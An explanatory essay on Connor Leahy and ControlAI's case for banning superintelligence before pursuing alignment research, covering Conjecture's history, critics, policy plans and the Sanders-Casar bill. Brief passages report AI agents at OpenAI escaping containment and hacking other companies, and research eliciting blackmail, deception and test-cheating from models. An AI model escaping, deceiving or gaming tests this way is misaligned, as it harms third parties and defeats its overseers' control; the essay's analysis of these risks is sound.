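# Connor Leahy and ControlAI's case for putting regulation before technical alignment research

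## Who are Connor Leahy and ControlAI, and how did their priorities change?

Connor Leahy is a German-American AI researcher and entrepreneur. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, an online community that built open language models, and in 2022 he co-founded Conjecture, a London company that tried to make AI systems controllable. Since March 2026 he has been US Director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Leahy and his colleagues argue that nobody can safely try to build a superintelligence that people control until governments enforce such a prohibition, and that political work should therefore come before alignment research at AI companies.

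Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that outperforms humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some writers compare it with individual people and others with humanity as a whole, a difference that matters when drafting a law. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. This work is necessary because developers do not write a modern system's behaviour line by line. They train a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to be useful, and test it to find out how it behaves.

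Leahy calls an artificial superintelligence (ASI) "controllable" if its builders can determine its behaviour, whether because it obeys them or because they gave it good values. An ASI ban is an enforced legal prohibition on developing superintelligence, normally an international one. Many proposals for such limits use compute as the measure, meaning the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, because inspectors can measure it more easily than intelligence.

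People who fear superintelligence disagree about where to focus their efforts. An alignment researcher at an AI company looks for methods that might make its next systems safe, and accepts that the company will keep building them. A campaigner for a ban tries to stop companies from building such systems until someone knows how to make them safe. One person can do both, as Leahy did for about three years, so they mostly disagree about which should come first and which should get new donations and graduates.

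### EleutherAI and the open models

In 2019, while still a student, Leahy trained a model similar to OpenAI's GPT-2 from his dormitory room. OpenAI was holding back the full GPT-2, and Leahy delayed releasing his own version after hearing the safety objections. In July 2020 he started EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao, at first to reproduce GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2. The group published The Pile, a large collection of training text, that December, and released GPT-Neo in March 2021. GPT-J followed in June 2021 with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and was then the largest open model of GPT-3's kind. The group released the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX in February 2022.

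The case for openness rested partly on safety, because some alignment research is possible only on a large trained model, and few people outside the big companies had one. But nobody can recall a model once it is public, so open release conflicts with the ban Leahy now wants. In 2023 *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, written by anonymous critics who included a technical AI safety researcher, argued that Leahy had helped to speed up the race. Its main example was Stability AI, a company with $100 million in funding that recruited much of its first team from EleutherAI's chat server. Stability published most of what it made, and the critics thought this would make a future moratorium much harder to enforce, if not impossible. They also reported that several people, including Dan Hendrycks, founder of the Center for AI Safety, had privately warned Leahy that an open-source collective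 would be hard to control.

### Conjecture

Leahy, Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in March 2022, according to Conjecture's *Our Story*. The founders called their subject the control problem, and the company explains it with the Wright brothers. Wilbur Wright held that an inventor should first build a machine that stays under control in all conditions, so that a motor failure would lead to a slow descent rather than a crash. Some of his rivals neglected this and died testing their aircraft. In Conjecture's analogy, large language models are the engines, and the aircraft has yet to be built. So Leahy already put control before power in 2022. His later campaign differed in seeking laws to restrain all AI developers, since a company can restrain only its own work.

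Conjecture raised about $10 million in its first year, mostly from venture capitalists. LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* (2022) lists its first research directions as new ways of thinking about language models, the history and philosophy of alignment, and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the numbers inside a model represent. Conjecture also worked on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at once, in the hope that each feature will match a concept people recognise. In *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (2026), a former Conjecture researcher writes that he "helped start the SAE boom" there. This is his assessment of his own work, but many researchers did go on to use SAEs.

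Conjecture (2022) reviewed its first eight months and conceded, among other things, that it had put too much effort into a well-known post on language models as "simulators", a framing that experienced researchers had not found helpful. When Leahy shared the review on the Alignment Forum, one commenter praised its candour and agreed that the company had not yet done anything to "cut at the hard core of alignment".

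By then the founders were moving to Cognitive Emulation, or CoEm. In *Conjecture*, a post for the company's second anniversary, Leahy (2024) explained why by separating two goals. Control, in this narrower sense, means knowing what a system can and cannot do and having it do exactly what people tell it. Alignment means getting a system to want what people want, which he called "monumentally harder". He wrote that nobody had a solution to alignment, so Conjecture would work on control.

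The programme began with the observation that a language model usually goes from question to answer by a route nobody can follow. CoEm's designers wanted to replace that route with steps like the ones a person would take. They would

1. break a cognitive task down into primitive building blocks;
2. make a system that performs each block with perfect accuracy, by training a language model further on narrow examples (many of them machine-made) and surrounding it with ordinary software;
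3. join the blocks together to carry out larger tasks.

To check an invoice against a contract, a CoEm might find the agreed and billed prices, compare them and report any difference, keeping a record of each step. An ordinary language model might do all this at once and get it right, but an auditor would have trouble saying how. *What is Conjecture's research agenda?* gives the example of chess, which a successful CoEm would play well for the same reasons humans do.

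The second step demands perfect accuracy, and long tasks need something close to it. If each step of a task succeeds with probability *p*, and errors are independent, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a hundred-step task succeeds only about 37% of the time. Leahy promised that a CoEm that could do a task once could repeat it any number of times without error, even if it wrote worse poetry than GPT-4.

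In February 2024 Leahy wrote that after "many months of dead ends" Conjecture had found its answer, was "all in on CoEm" and had never been so certain of a path forward. He mentioned first enterprise customers but gave no test results. By December 2024 Conjecture had published a roadmap for what it now called "Cognitive Software", and fifteen months later Leahy announced that the whole project was ending. The certainty he expressed in 2024 was misplaced, at least about what Conjecture itself would achieve. The project's end doesn't show that CoEm was impossible, since start-ups also fail for lack of customers or money.

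### What the 2023 critics said

Some people had doubted Conjecture much earlier. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* rated most of the company's public research below the average machine-learning conference paper. The critics thought that even combined, the posts would at best meet the much lower bar for a workshop paper. They also complained of unstated assumptions and evidence that looked cherry-picked. They called CoEm extremely ambitious and said outsiders could hardly judge it because Conjecture kept the details secret under a policy against spreading dangerous findings. The policy also meant that only Leahy had a view of every project. Many of the interpretability researchers had left after the change of direction.

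The critics also questioned Leahy's trustworthiness. One experienced safety researcher recalled him saying that he would tell investors Conjecture was very interested in making products, when its main concern was safety. Others had told the critics that Conjecture presented itself to government as having more standing among safety researchers than it did, and that its outreach was damaging goodwill with policymakers. The critics advised people against working there and opposed further funding until the company dealt with their concerns.

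Conjecture saw a draft of the critique, and the critics published its response with their post. By their account, the company readily admitted that its research team was young and inexperienced, and said it was now much more excited about CoEm than its older work. Conjecture did not accept all the criticism. Its own review said it had invested too much in legibility and polish, while the critics found many of its posts hard to understand.

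Anybody can check the complaint about research against the posts, and the later popularity of sparse autoencoders counts somewhat against it. The complaints about conduct are harder to weigh because they come from unnamed people through unnamed authors, who could give no details and acknowledged that this made it difficult for Conjecture to answer. If these complaints are true, a lawmaker has less reason to take Leahy's word on the state of alignment research. But the case for a ban doesn't depend on his word, because what Conjecture published in 2022 doesn't affect how hard superintelligence is to control.

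A company of about twenty people, with $10 million and (if the critics were right) weak methods, is a poor test of whether alignment research can succeed, so its failure does little to support Leahy's argument that researchers elsewhere will fail too.

### Governance before the move

Leahy was calling for government action long before Conjecture ended. In February 2023 he was already dismissing reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of making language models behave. In this method, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones they preferred. Leahy compared the result to a smiling mask on something alien. In March he signed the open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May he signed a one-sentence statement that listed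 the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

That November, Leahy spoke at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain. He had warned beforehand that it might avoid discussing systems more capable than humans. If people build such systems and cannot control them, he said, "the future belongs to them, not us". By then he was working with ControlAI to press governments for a pause on AGI. He had also become critical of interpretability, once his company's speciality, and told an audience at MIT that by default it would probably make things more dangerous.

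In October 2024, Leahy, Alfour, Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi published *The Compendium*, which explains why they expect the race to AGI to end in catastrophe. ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, its plan for preventing that catastrophe, the same month.

### ControlAI

Andrea Miotti is ControlAI's founder and chief executive. According to its *About Us* page, the group drafts bills, lobbies politicians and makes videos for the public. It is a non-profit company in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, the tax category for non-profits that want to lobby freely. Its central demand is a global ban on developing superintelligence.

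ControlAI has close ties to Conjecture. Before *The Compendium*, Miotti and Alfour co-wrote a post on how near AGI was, which LessWrong files under Conjecture. Shimi, now a policy researcher at ControlAI, ran Conjecture's short-lived incubator for independent alignment researchers in 2022. The two organisations' agreement about superintelligence therefore reflects the shared view of one circle of people rather than two independent judgments.

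Accounts differ on whether Leahy helped to found ControlAI. Longterm Wiki's *Personnel*, a database entry that a language model checked against a single source, lists him as "Co-Founder & Advisor" from November 2023. But ControlAI's page *Andrea Miotti* calls Miotti the founder, and its staff biography of Leahy, *Connor Leahy*, credits him with founding only EleutherAI and Conjecture. "Adviser" is therefore the safer description of his role before 2026.

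Leahy became an employee of ControlAI in March 2026, when he announced the end of Conjecture in a retrospective on his blog. He now leads ControlAI's American work, which is mostly briefing members of Congress and their staff.

Leahy signed the pause letter when CoEm was new, and he was campaigning for a pause in the same months in which he felt surest that CoEm would work, so disappointment with CoEm doesn't explain his turn to politics. The two efforts were compatible, because CoEm was a plan for useful systems with known limits, which an ASI ban would have allowed. In an online comment from his last years at Conjecture, he called governance "another mandatory ingredient" of a good outcome, alongside better technical work. He added that unless something stops reckless actors from building machines that kill everyone, people die, and "All the technical alignment research in the world is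 irrelevant to this point."

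## Why do they think alignment research cannot come first?

In *The Compendium*, Leahy, Alfour and colleagues do not claim that alignment is impossible. They rank it among the hardest problems people have ever taken on, and suspect that there is too little time left to solve it. Their argument has five premises:

1. Developers grow AI systems and do not design them. Nobody has a formal theory of intelligence, and progress comes mostly from spending more money and compute, with little need for new insight.
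2. Once AI can do everything a person can do on a computer, it can do AI research too, and will quickly reach superintelligence.
3. Coexisting with superintelligence requires Nobel-level breakthroughs, billions or trillions of dollars, and progress in fields that resist scientific understanding.
4. Technical safety work is not on track to solve the problem.
5. The companies racing to build AGI have co-opted much of the safety field, while they cut corners and undermine regulation.

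If all five are true, superintelligence will arrive before anybody can control it, unless somebody stops the race.

Leahy's group is almost as critical of existing governance work, which it considers ill-equipped to stop the race and also often co-opted. For example, it objects to the plan to wait until AI crosses some danger threshold before regulating, arguing that people dispute each threshold just as AI reaches it and redefine "real AI" as something still to come. The group's argument therefore favours stopping the race rather than policy work in general.

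### How hard is alignment?

Few researchers would dispute that developers grow AI, a claim Leahy also discussed in the Future of Life Institute interview *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024). They disagree about whether anybody needs to understand a system to make it safe. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works at OpenAI, thinks nobody does. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he points out that people already control corporations and large computer programs without fully understanding them, by holding them to specifications, regulations and contracts. But corporations consist of people, whom courts can punish and whose motives are familiar. Barak also admits that nobody yet knows how to make AI comply with a specification as reliably as high-stakes uses demand.

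Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, thinks the methods researchers already have will be enough. He quit his job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. In 2019 prominent researchers were debating whether AI could understand human values, because the leading systems learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. Language models learn from human writing, and Garriga-Alonso says they now understand human values "fairly innately". That removes one old difficulty, but a model can understand human values without sharing them.

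His other argument is that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it. A new model costs a great deal and improves fairly slowly during training, so he doesn't expect any single model to gain a sudden, decisive lead. This is close to *The Compendium*'s own first premise, that progress depends on resources, which suggests it should be gradual and easy to see coming. To argue for a sudden catastrophe, Leahy's group needs its second premise, that AI researchers will make progress abrupt. A lot therefore depends on how long AI stays near the human level. One reader of *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) own case for alarm, thought that three years of work on near-human systems would make an AI takeover look about a third as likely.

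People can also accept that alignment is a vast problem without concluding that it should wait. The International Center for Future Generations, in *We have no Science of safe AI*, calls safe AI "an unsolved scientific problem" and wants policymakers to build the missing science. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) notes that before GPT-3, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, and that MIRI admits its theoretical work from that period failed. A pause may therefore slow alignment too if it takes away the systems researchers need to study. This objection is weaker against an ASI ban than against a halt to all AI, because a ban would leave researchers with today's models, which are far more capable than anything they had in 2023.

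ControlAI has some recent evidence of co-option. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which judged whether a model was too dangerous. OpenAI had just announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities, its most serious rating, in one of its systems. Still, company researchers don't appear to have been silenced. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field was still working "on easy mode", and OpenAI made the announcement about hacking abilities itself. These examples show that the companies can admit to danger, but they don't establish that safety staff can stop a launch.

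### Does alignment research speed up AI?

Leahy told his MIT audience in 2023 that interpretability would be dangerous by default. His technical reason was that an AGI would do much of its thinking through its surroundings, by taking notes, running programs and learning as it went, so a researcher who could read the model's internals would still miss a lot. His political reason was that companies have strong incentives to use interpretability findings to build more powerful systems, and few incentives to accept closer supervision.

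Alex Amadori of ControlAI extends this to the whole field. In *The Three Filters*, a personal essay that mostly matches his employer's views, he writes that "all alignment work is capabilities work". His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method Leahy had compared to a smiling mask. RLHF made models more obedient but also much more useful, and Amadori thinks the systems built with it were more likely to do dangerous things than earlier ones.

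The deeper cause, he argues, is that capabilities are easier to measure than safety. If researchers learned to read a model's internal algorithms, engineers could immediately test whether a change made the model better at programming, and could automate the search for more such changes. But a person with good judgment would have to check whether a change made the model safer, so safety would improve only as fast as people could do that work, and more slowly than capabilities.

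One reader objected in the comments on *The Three Filters* that RLHF began as a capabilities technique, so it was a poor example. Alignment researchers mostly want to suppress behaviour, while capabilities researchers want to unlock it, so a tool for one may not help with the other. For example, researchers can find the pattern of activity inside a model that goes with unkindness and subtract it, but they have not found a "smart" pattern to add.

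So the word "all" is too strong, but the overlap is real, and Barak also describes safety and alignment as AI capabilities. He sees some good in this, since companies will pay for safety as their customers come to need it. But he doesn't expect them to pay soon enough. He notes that commercial aviation took 50 years to cut its death rate per kilometre about a hundredfold, even though it had every incentive to hurry.

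### The argument about order

In April 2026 Leahy published an argument that doesn't depend on how hard alignment is. In *You can only build safe ASI if ASI is globally banned* he grants his opponents a research agenda that really would produce controllable ASI, and asks what happens while they carry it out:

1. Nobody can build a controllable ASI without learning a great many things about intelligence and how to create it.
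2. An unsafe ASI is "vastly easier" to build and lies on the same technical path.
3. So the project will know how to build an unsafe ASI before it knows how to build a controllable one.
4. In the meantime somebody may build the unsafe one: the project by accident, a member who leaves, or a stranger who reads its papers.

Leahy sees three ways an alignment project could avoid leading to unsafe ASI. The project could keep absolute secrecy and control over its work. It could follow a technical path so different that its discoveries wouldn't help anybody building an unsafe system. Or governments could already have banned ASI worldwide, with powerful enforcement. He writes that nobody he knows with such an agenda can say how to avoid building the unsafe version along the way, so he makes the ban a precondition for starting. The same reasoning underlies MAGIC, a proposal to give one multinational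 body the sole right to do advanced AI research.

Let *g* be the number of years between knowing how to build an unsafe ASI and knowing how to build a controllable one, and let *h* be the chance in any one year that somebody builds the unsafe kind. The chance that nobody builds an unsafe ASI during the gap is (1 − *h*)*ᵍ*. With invented figures of 10% for *h* and ten years for *g*, that chance is about 35%. A ban that cuts *h* to 1% raises it to about 90%. Without a ban, alignment research that shortens the gap to two years raises it to 81%.

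So the gap alone doesn't show that a ban must come first. A reader of the essay made a similar point, that a ban gives people time to narrow the gap while some safety research works on it "from the other end". Leahy's order follows only if nobody can narrow the gap fast enough, or if research meant to narrow it also teaches more people to build the unsafe version. The second condition repeats the claim about capabilities, which is only partly true. In support of the first, another reader argued that nobody can know how wide the gap is, and that each developer will cut corners for fear of the others.

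Some critics deny that there is much of a gap. One commenter argued that an AI is useless to its builders unless it does what they want, so they have to solve most of the control problem anyway. He wrote that RLHF made GPT-3.5 vastly more useful than GPT-3, though it was not vastly more intelligent, and he attributes Anthropic's lead to its obsession with control. Amadori persuasively replies that companies make a system only as safe as it must be for people to use it. A programmer won't accept an AI that cheats on every test, but will accept one whose cheating he can usually catch. Commercial pressure removes the failures that customers notice, which would not include one that first appears in a superintelligence.

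Another commenter suggested that very intelligent systems might develop good values by themselves, which could make unsafe systems harder to build than safe ones. The commenter noted that somebody would have to know this was true before relying on it.

Leahy's exceptions are as narrow as he suggests. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that secrecy would raise the risk of losing control, as well as concentrating power. Secrecy would also be hard to keep, though a critic of *The Three Filters* noted that Soviet spies took years to steal the atomic secrets, and that an advanced AI could help a company guard its own. Another reader answered that Anthropic was still at least a year away from the second-highest of five security levels, and that spies do not only work through computers. Nobody in these exchanges proposed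 a wholly separate technical path.

### Could safe systems contain an unsafe one?

Barak questioned the essay's assumption that the world would not survive one unsafe ASI. He had argued in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that the harm an agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea, with its present weapons, might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. Barak treats compute as a rough measure of intelligence and divides it among attackers, defenders and everyone simply doing business. As long as the defenders have far more compute than the attackers, he expects the world to survive a misaligned superintelligence. In the comments under Leahy's essay, he applied this to leaks, arguing that a stolen or runaway ASI would not have much compute.

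One of the two kinds of reply was that attack may take far fewer resources than defence, since an AI with little compute might still help somebody obtain and release smallpox. Barak answered that the attacker's advantage is finite, so a large enough majority should make up for it. That may be true, but nobody knows how large a majority it would take, and for a pathogen it might be very large.

The other argument is stronger. The unsafe system may be the company's own best model, running on the company's servers with most of its compute, in which case it need not escape. Barak said that OpenAI was aware of the risks of using new models internally and was monitoring for them. When a commenter asked whether he would debate the point with an outside expert, he declined because an outsider would not know the details of OpenAI's set-up. He pointed to the company's published safety reports and its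 work with third parties.

Barak's majority has to consist of aligned systems, so his argument works only if alignment has mostly succeeded by the time the first superintelligence appears. It is a good answer to the worry about leaks and stolen research, but it doesn't help with Leahy's other case, in which the leading project builds the unsafe system by accident.

### The Three Filters

Amadori goes further than Leahy and argues that alignment research would fail to save anybody even if it succeeded. He names three dangers, or filters, and holds that a plan has to get past all of them:

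- War. A nuclear power that expects to lose the race will see its rival's ASI as the end of its own state, and will attack while it still can.
- Misaligned AI. Developers under pressure to win will deploy systems before they are safe.
- A "nightmare singleton". Whoever controls the first ASI can take permanent control of the world. That will probably not be the careful company that built it, because a government will have taken over the project by then.

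Better alignment methods address only the danger of misaligned AI. Leahy's essay touches on other dangers, since he regards any unilateral attempt to build ASI as an open threat of violent conquest.

Several readers of *The Three Filters* thought Amadori was much too confident. One said he was doing politics as a physicist might, with too little regard for practical obstacles and for how cautious real governments are. Another doubted that a large lead in AI would make conquest easy, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos was well ahead of the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 and nobody thought this let the United States take over China. A third suggested that one company might gain a decisive lead before anybody noticed and then align its system successfully. Amadori replied that this company would have to rule the world to keep its lead, which would still make it a singleton.

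That reply is sound, and so is the general point that an obedient superintelligence could serve a dictator. But Amadori also writes that a theory focused entirely on technical safety "fails trivially", and his argument shows only that such a theory is incomplete. By his own account, a ban is incomplete too. When a reader objected that some secret project would eventually break it, he answered that governments would treat such projects as acts of war, but agreed that a ban would not solve the problem forever. It would give people "extra decades" to work out a solution, which would have to include alignment.

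### Can AI do the alignment research?

Many people at AI companies hope to speed up alignment research by having AI do it. A system as good as a human expert could run thousands of alignment projects at once. Weaker, trusted models would monitor stronger ones, an approach called scalable oversight. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that the basic methods of oversight had worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models far exceed human ability.

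Barak, who does not support Leahy, also doubts the plan. He doesn't expect a quiet period between the first AI that can do expert research and the wide use of powerful AI. He thinks safety will come from many layers of protection rather than one brilliant discovery, and that people have to start building those layers now. Amadori adds that AI research will be one of the first jobs of its difficulty that companies hand over to AI, so they won't have tested it on anything comparable first.

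### What do today's models show?

Safety researchers study misbehaviour using "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology. They build a small artificial setting, try to make a real model misbehave in it, see how hard that is, and test remedies where they can measure success. According to Transformer, research designed to bring out bad behaviour has turned up blackmail, deception and cheating. Such research shows what models can do, but not how often they do it in ordinary use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks problems are especially likely when systems go from being less powerful than people to more powerful, because they will then have many more ways to act and to hide what they do. He has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

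On the other side, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, even if alignment made no further progress. He told Transformer that current models were more aligned than he had anticipated. His figure is a personal judgment and, like Garriga-Alonso's resignation, it came before that summer's incidents. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents at OpenAI got loose in May, reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. All three writers want a ban, and their account reflects that, but OpenAI has acknowledged the hacking.

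Bad results on present models are stronger evidence about superintelligence than good ones. If a company cannot contain today's agents, there is little reason to trust it with a system that is much better at escaping. Good behaviour today comes from models whose mistakes people can mostly still find and train away, and nobody has tested what happens when they can't. Yet the escapes at OpenAI are also an example of the cycle Garriga-Alonso relies on, since people found out that agents had got loose and developers still have the chance to learn from it. The cycle was slow, though. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, OpenAI did not admit to the escapes until the end of July, and the worst details emerged only in August. Leahy has to show that this cycle will break down before developers have learned enough from it, and no experiment so far settles that.

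Some of the researchers who think alignment is solvable also want political help, though they don't argue that research should wait for regulation. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, told Transformer that companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" and will not do so without regulation. Greenblatt thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that safety depends partly on the ability to restrain AI development, along with progress in safety research and the ability to judge risks.

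## What do they want governments to do, and could it hold?

ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, takes the risk of extinction as given and sets out what governments would have to do to remove that risk for at least 20 years. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti called it a plan for humanity "to survive superintelligence and thrive". Its three phases are Safety, Stability and Flourishing.

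### The three phases

In the Safety phase the goal is that nobody builds a superintelligence for 20 years, which has to be long enough for the work of the other two phases. Countries would pass laws at home straight away to meet four conditions:

- No AI improves other AIs.
- No AI is able to break out of the environment its developers run it in.
- No AI is "unbounded", meaning that its developers can't show in advance what it will be unable to do.
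- No AI becomes generally intelligent enough to reach a superhuman level across general tasks.

The ban on self-improvement is meant to stop AI from taking over AI research, the step Leahy's group fears most. It covers only what the plan calls "found" systems, which are produced by a mathematical search such as training. A programmer could still use ordinary software to build a model, but could not have a language model design its successor. One commenter on the plan thought the ban would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful, and preferred the plan's other three conditions.

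The rule on unbounded AI is probably the most demanding. A program that only looks for tumours in scans would meet it easily, but a general language model would have difficulty meeting it, because its developers mostly find out what it can do by testing it after training.

To limit general intelligence, a national regulator would issue licences. A developer would need one to train a model above a compute threshold, and the operator of a large data centre would need one too.

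National laws will not last if each country suspects the others of cheating, so the Stability phase would add an international system to those laws. The phase requires that dangerous AI not spread, that countries share institutions, that each country can check whether the others keep their promises, and that members benefit from joining. An international commission would oversee the rules, a tribunal would hear disputes, and a joint laboratory called GUARD would do research.

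GUARD resembles the older MAGIC proposal. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single, highly secure research body whose member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits equitably. Miotti was working at Conjecture at the time.

The plan returns to alignment in its Flourishing phase, which aims for transformative AI under human control. Its main task is to develop a science of intelligence, including a way to measure it. Engineers could then design a system to be safe and calculate its limits beforehand, as they do for a bridge. So the plan postpones work on controlling very powerful systems and moves it from competing companies to public institutions.

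This arrangement addresses two of the dangers in Leahy's case for regulating first: an employee could leave to build an unsafe ASI, or a stranger could build one from published papers. It does less to prevent accidents. If the new science needs experiments on systems stronger than today's, the joint laboratory will have to run them, and it could make the same mistake as a company, though it would be under less pressure to hurry. A single laboratory would also be an attractive target for a government takeover, an outcome close to Amadori's "nightmare singleton".

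### Why not stop the data centres?

In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour reject a ban on building data centres in the United States, though many opponents of AI want such bans. They argue that companies would instead spend the money on better algorithms, run them in the data centres they already have, or build in places such as the United Arab Emirates, and that Chinese companies that want superintelligence, such as Alibaba, would carry on regardless.

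Their other reason is military and economic. They distinguish ASI from its "precursors", the chips, techniques and existing models needed to build it. Precursors have many other uses, including in war, biology and programming, so a country that gives them up alone weakens itself, which Leahy and Alfour call unilateral disarmament. They think a country should ban ASI itself even if no other country does, because a superintelligence that nobody can control is no use to its owner.

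They oppose deregulation just as strongly. They think American AI companies already give away strategic assets by publishing techniques, letting rivals copy models through public access, and guarding their systems poorly. They also object to open-source releases, although Leahy started out at EleutherAI, which released its models openly.

The distinction between ASI and its precursors is sensible but hard to enforce, because inspectors have only precursors to inspect until an ASI exists. A country that bans ASI but not its precursors can punish a company that announces it is building ASI, as several have, but it can do little about a company that simply keeps improving its models.

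Leahy and Alfour now want limits on precursors to take effect only once enough countries have joined, which is also hard to reconcile with the earlier plan. In the Safety phase, countries would license training runs and stop AI from improving AI domestically before any treaty, and both measures are limits on precursors. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* likewise calls for individual nations to adopt its measures first and then press for a treaty. Waiting for other countries is easier to defend in Washington, but it would delay much of the Safety phase until the Stability phase.

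### The Sanders-Casar bill

After AI agents had attacked outside computer systems in the summer of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. They introduced it on 23 September. It was the first bill in Congress to propose banning the development of superintelligence, and it would do the following:

- **Ban.** Nobody could develop or deploy ASI, ever.
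- **Pause.** Work on "advanced" AI would stop at once. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that this means systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the figure at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.
- **Agency.** A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write safety rules, and the pause would end once it was fully staffed and had done so. Companies would then need a charter, and would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it.
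- **Penalties.** People could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, call the "corporate death penalty".

The department would also supervise the destruction of any ASI that somebody had built, and work with the State Department towards an international ban.

By Leahy and Alfour's standard, the bill is right to impose a permanent ban, even if America acts alone, and to seek a treaty. The pause is harder to reconcile with their essay. It would take effect immediately, whatever China did, and would stop the kind of work they consider strategically valuable. The pause would fit their principles only if the sponsors made it conditional on other countries joining.

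How the pause ends is another problem. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or could quickly fill them with people who would write weak rules. Either way, the length of the pause would depend more on politics than on progress in safety.

The bill has not become law. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) thought it unlikely to pass a Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The bill lapses when that Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again. In November Casar was already talking of a "skinny bill" for the new Congress, which would deal only with AI that designs and builds better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it. Such a bill would be close to the first condition of *A Narrow Path*.

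In Britain, ControlAI has drafted its own AI bill and has been asking the government to adopt its policies. The draft has no legal force unless Parliament passes it.

### Would the bill ban AI already in use?

Sanders announced the bill on the day OpenAI released its Astra model. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. The sponsors' summary from that day defined ASI as a system able to "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that somebody could easily modify to do so. If Astra did qualify as AGI, this definition would have covered it.

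The bill they introduced three weeks later has a narrower definition. To meet it, a system must either beat human performance in most domains or tasks, or be able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A court would still have to decide which tasks count, which humans to compare the system with, and how anyone could safely test whether it could disempower humanity.

The bigger difficulty is in another clause of the bill, which forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions the ability to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Another is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

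Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November, pointed out that the sponsors' press release describes current models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list, so by the sponsors' description the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current models. Its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Schlangen is right about the most capable models, unless a court reads the list much more narrowly than its wording suggests. Casar has said, correctly, that the bill would not pause all AI systems, since a simple image classifier has none of the listed traits.

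Legislators often end up with lists like this because they can't turn the harm they fear into a test an inspector can apply. The American assault weapons ban of 1994 named some makes and models and identified other weapons by features such as the type of grip. Features are easier to check than danger, but manufacturers can design around them, and a feature may be harmless by itself. For example, almost any capable language model is able to deceive, since it can write a convincing lie when a novelist asks for one. The sponsors could set a minimum level for each trait, but then somebody would have to measure it.

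*A Narrow Path* has similar problems. Giftson (2025), in *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, reviewed its six Safety-phase policies, found vague definitions, and judged the rules on capabilities technically unsound. The review was a short project for a policy sprint, so it is weak evidence on its own, but the Sanders-Casar bill shows the same vagueness in legislative text.

### Can a country stop alone?

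Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, told the Senate in 2023 that America needed an AI agency, and he is open to a pause lasting years. But Marcus (2026) criticises the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He opposes a permanent and unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI, which he considers too broad and "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He also thinks the sponsors underestimate how hard it is to measure AI, and fears that authoritarian rulers would manipulate the rules.

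Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which would let developers build more powerful systems only once they had shown an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could align, control and oversee those systems. He argues that this gives companies a high standard to aim for, whereas only another act of Congress could undo a permanent ban.

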